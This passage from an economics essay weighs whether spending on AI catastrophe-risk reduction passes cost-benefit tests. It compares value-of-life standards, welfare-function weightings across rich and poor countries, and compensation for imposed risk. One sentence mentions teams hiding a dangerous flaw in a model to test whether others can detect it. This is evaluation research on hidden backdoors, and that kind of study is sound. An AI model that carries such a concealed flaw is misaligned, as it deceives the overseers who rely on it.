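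**Can any part of the estimate be checked?** Martin and Pindyck cite a 2004 estimate by the political scientist Graham Allison that the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack was about 7% a year. If he was right, the 22 years since then had only about a 1-in-5 chance of passing without an attack (own calculation). That they did is a reason to lower the estimate, though it doesn't refute him. AI researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities, much as engineers can test a valve, but they can't yet turn the result into a probability of catastrophe.

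Some AI safety research could speed up the development of dangerous systems enough to do more harm than good, whereas a fallout shelter is unlikely to kill the people inside.

The plan to build vaccine factories in advance remains worthwhile unless pandemics are 20 times rarer than estimated. A $1 billion AI programme has less room for error. In the middle case, saving an American life costs $2.9 million, so the programme would still be worthwhile at the official value of a life if the estimate were about five times too optimistic. But the low case is about 250 times worse than the middle one, so it fails (own calculations).

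By these tests, the risk from AI is much more credible than the stranger's device. The superforecasters' 0.4% and the researchers' 10% are not tiny probabilities, and they come from many people who were not trying to sell a device. The case is weaker on whether the spending would reduce the risk. A programme needs to achieve a cut of only 1 in 4.8 million, but the small size of that number is not evidence that any programme has achieved it.

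Martin and Pindyck suggest trying a range of values to find which unknowns matter most, then researching those. For AI, this favours work whose results can be checked along the way. For example, one team could hide a dangerous flaw in a model and see whether another team's method finds it. If the method keeps failing, the funder can stop paying for it.

### Which price should AI spending have to match?

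Air marshals cost about $272 million per life saved in 2024 dollars, by Stewart and Mueller's original estimate. A $1 billion AI programme could match that by saving four people. But if the marshals are a waste of money, matching them shows only that the AI programme might be no more wasteful. Past safety rules also vary so widely in cost per life saved that an advocate can find one to justify almost any programme.

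More demanding standards are available.

| Standard | Price per life | Lives $1 billion must save | Cut needed if all Americans would die | Cut needed if everyone would die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air marshals | $272 million | 4 | 1 in 92 million | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| US transport department | $14.2 million | 70 | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Health threshold of $100,000 per life-year | $4 million | 250 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 33 million |
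| British official value | about $3 million | 330 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 25 million |
| Health threshold of $50,000 per life-year | $2 million | 500 | 1 in 680,000 | 1 in 16 million |
| Vaccine factories built in advance | up to $200,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Global health charities | about $5,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 41,000 |

*Own calculation, without discounting. Prices are in US dollars of 2024 for the marshals and the British value, 2025 for the transport department and 2021 for vaccines. The health thresholds have no stated price year, and the table assumes 40 healthy years left per person. The charity price is the figure for GiveWell's recommended charities that a commenter gave in 2025.*

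The official value shows whether a programme is worth doing at all, and the cheaper standards show whether the same money could save more people elsewhere. A government with a fixed safety budget should consider both, because governments have often passed over cheap measures, such as the extra cockpit barriers.

In *Rethinking the Value of Life*, the economist Broughel argues that the VSL itself leaves out what else the money could do. He imagines a dying billionaire with no heirs who would spend his whole fortune on a few more hours of life support. The same billions could keep hundreds of other people alive for much longer. Instead of using the VSL, Broughel would value a life by the person's financial contribution to the economy.

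A crude version of his approach still sets a fairly low bar for AI spending. If 40 years of American GDP are worth $800 trillion, as Martin and Pindyck estimate, a 1-in-800,000 cut in the chance of losing all of it justifies spending $1 billion. That is only about six times the cut needed at the official value, even though this method puts no value on life except as a source of output (own calculation).

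The strongest reply to the charity comparison is that public money would rarely go to those charities anyway. A US agency that turns down an AI programme will probably spend the money on another American programme or not spend it. The official value is then a fair minimum standard for the AI programme, and the best unfunded American measure is a fair comparison. This reply doesn't apply to private donors, who can give the money to a health charity instead.

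Whether AI risk reduction counts as cheap can depend on the standard used. In the middle case for a $1 billion programme, each life saved costs $2.9 million if only Americans count and $120,000 if everyone does. The first figure is below the American official value and between the two health thresholds. The second is about the same as for the vaccine factories but 24 times as high as for the charities (own calculations). A donor who chooses AI safety over global health therefore needs to believe something closer to the high case or give weight to future generations.

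### Whose lives count, and who agreed to the risk?

People with more money will pay more for safety. Broughel cites a 2017 study by Viscusi and Masterman that put the average VSL at around $100,000 in Ethiopia and more than $16 million in Norway. If an analyst used each country's own figure to value the deaths from a global catastrophe, about 160 Ethiopians would count as much as one Norwegian.

Agencies avoid this problem within a country by using one average for everyone. But as Broughel points out, the average doesn't reflect what each person would choose. Poorer people can lose if they have to help pay for more safety than they would buy themselves. This loss hardly matters for a $1 billion programme, which costs about $3 per American, but it could matter for a $400 billion package, which costs about $1,200 per American.

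*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) examines an alternative called a social welfare function. The analyst estimates each person's wellbeing under each policy and combines the results. A *utilitarian* function adds them up, while a *prioritarian* function gives more weight to improvements for people who are worse off.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a Norwegian is 160 times as rich as an Ethiopian, both have the same chance of survival, and wellbeing rises with the square root of wealth. The table shows how much the same small cut in risk counts for the Norwegian relative to the Ethiopian.

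| Method | Norwegian's weight |
|---|---|
| Adding up willingness to pay | 160 |
| Utilitarian | 13 |
| Prioritarian, moderate priority to the worse off | 3.6 |
| Prioritarian, stronger priority | 1 |

*Own illustration using Adler, Hammitt and Treich's formulas. It assumes that money has no value to the dead. The last two rows apply a square root and a logarithm to each person's expected wellbeing.*

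With an even stronger priority for the worse off, the Ethiopian would count for more than the Norwegian. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison in *Fair innings?*, using American data on survival and income. They found that a moderate priority for the worse off matches the widely held views that the young should come first and that income should make no difference.

Adler and colleagues show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the standard utilitarian and prioritarian functions all treat 1,000 deaths in one disaster as no worse than 1,000 separate deaths. An analyst can change the formula to penalise large disasters, but none of the methods they examined can both do that and favour spreading risk evenly between people.

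For AI risk, using a welfare function mainly changes how much weight people in poor countries get. If a catastrophe killed everyone, most of the dead would be people outside the United States, who count for much more under a welfare function than when analysts add up willingness to pay. The fairness objection therefore tends to strengthen the case for reducing the risk. It also affects who should pay, because a dollar of tax reduces a rich person's wellbeing less than a poor person's.

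Someone who believes that AI developers have no right to endanger the public will ask how much the developers would have to pay people to accept the danger, not how much people would pay to be safe. Martin and Pindyck say they would expect a person to be "willing to pay much more than the VSL" to avoid certain death. A person couldn't pay that much if the VSL is seven times everything they will ever spend, but they could certainly demand more than the VSL in compensation.

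The couple with $3.2 million would pay about $209,000 to remove a 1% risk to each of them, and would want about $243,000 to accept one. For a 10% risk, they would pay $1.3 million to remove it but want $11 million to accept it. Above 12.5%, no sum would persuade them to accept the risk (own calculation, assuming risk aversion of 2 and that money is of no use to the dead). The VSL therefore understates the harm when a company imposes a large risk on people who haven't agreed to it, and overstates what those people could pay to prevent it.

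The best reply is that someone still has to set a budget. A right not to be endangered is a good reason to set a tolerable-risk limit, like the Dutch one for floods, or to make a developer show that a system is safe before releasing it. But a government can't use it to decide whether to spend $1 billion or $10 billion on safety research, because the money has to come from other people who also have claims on it.
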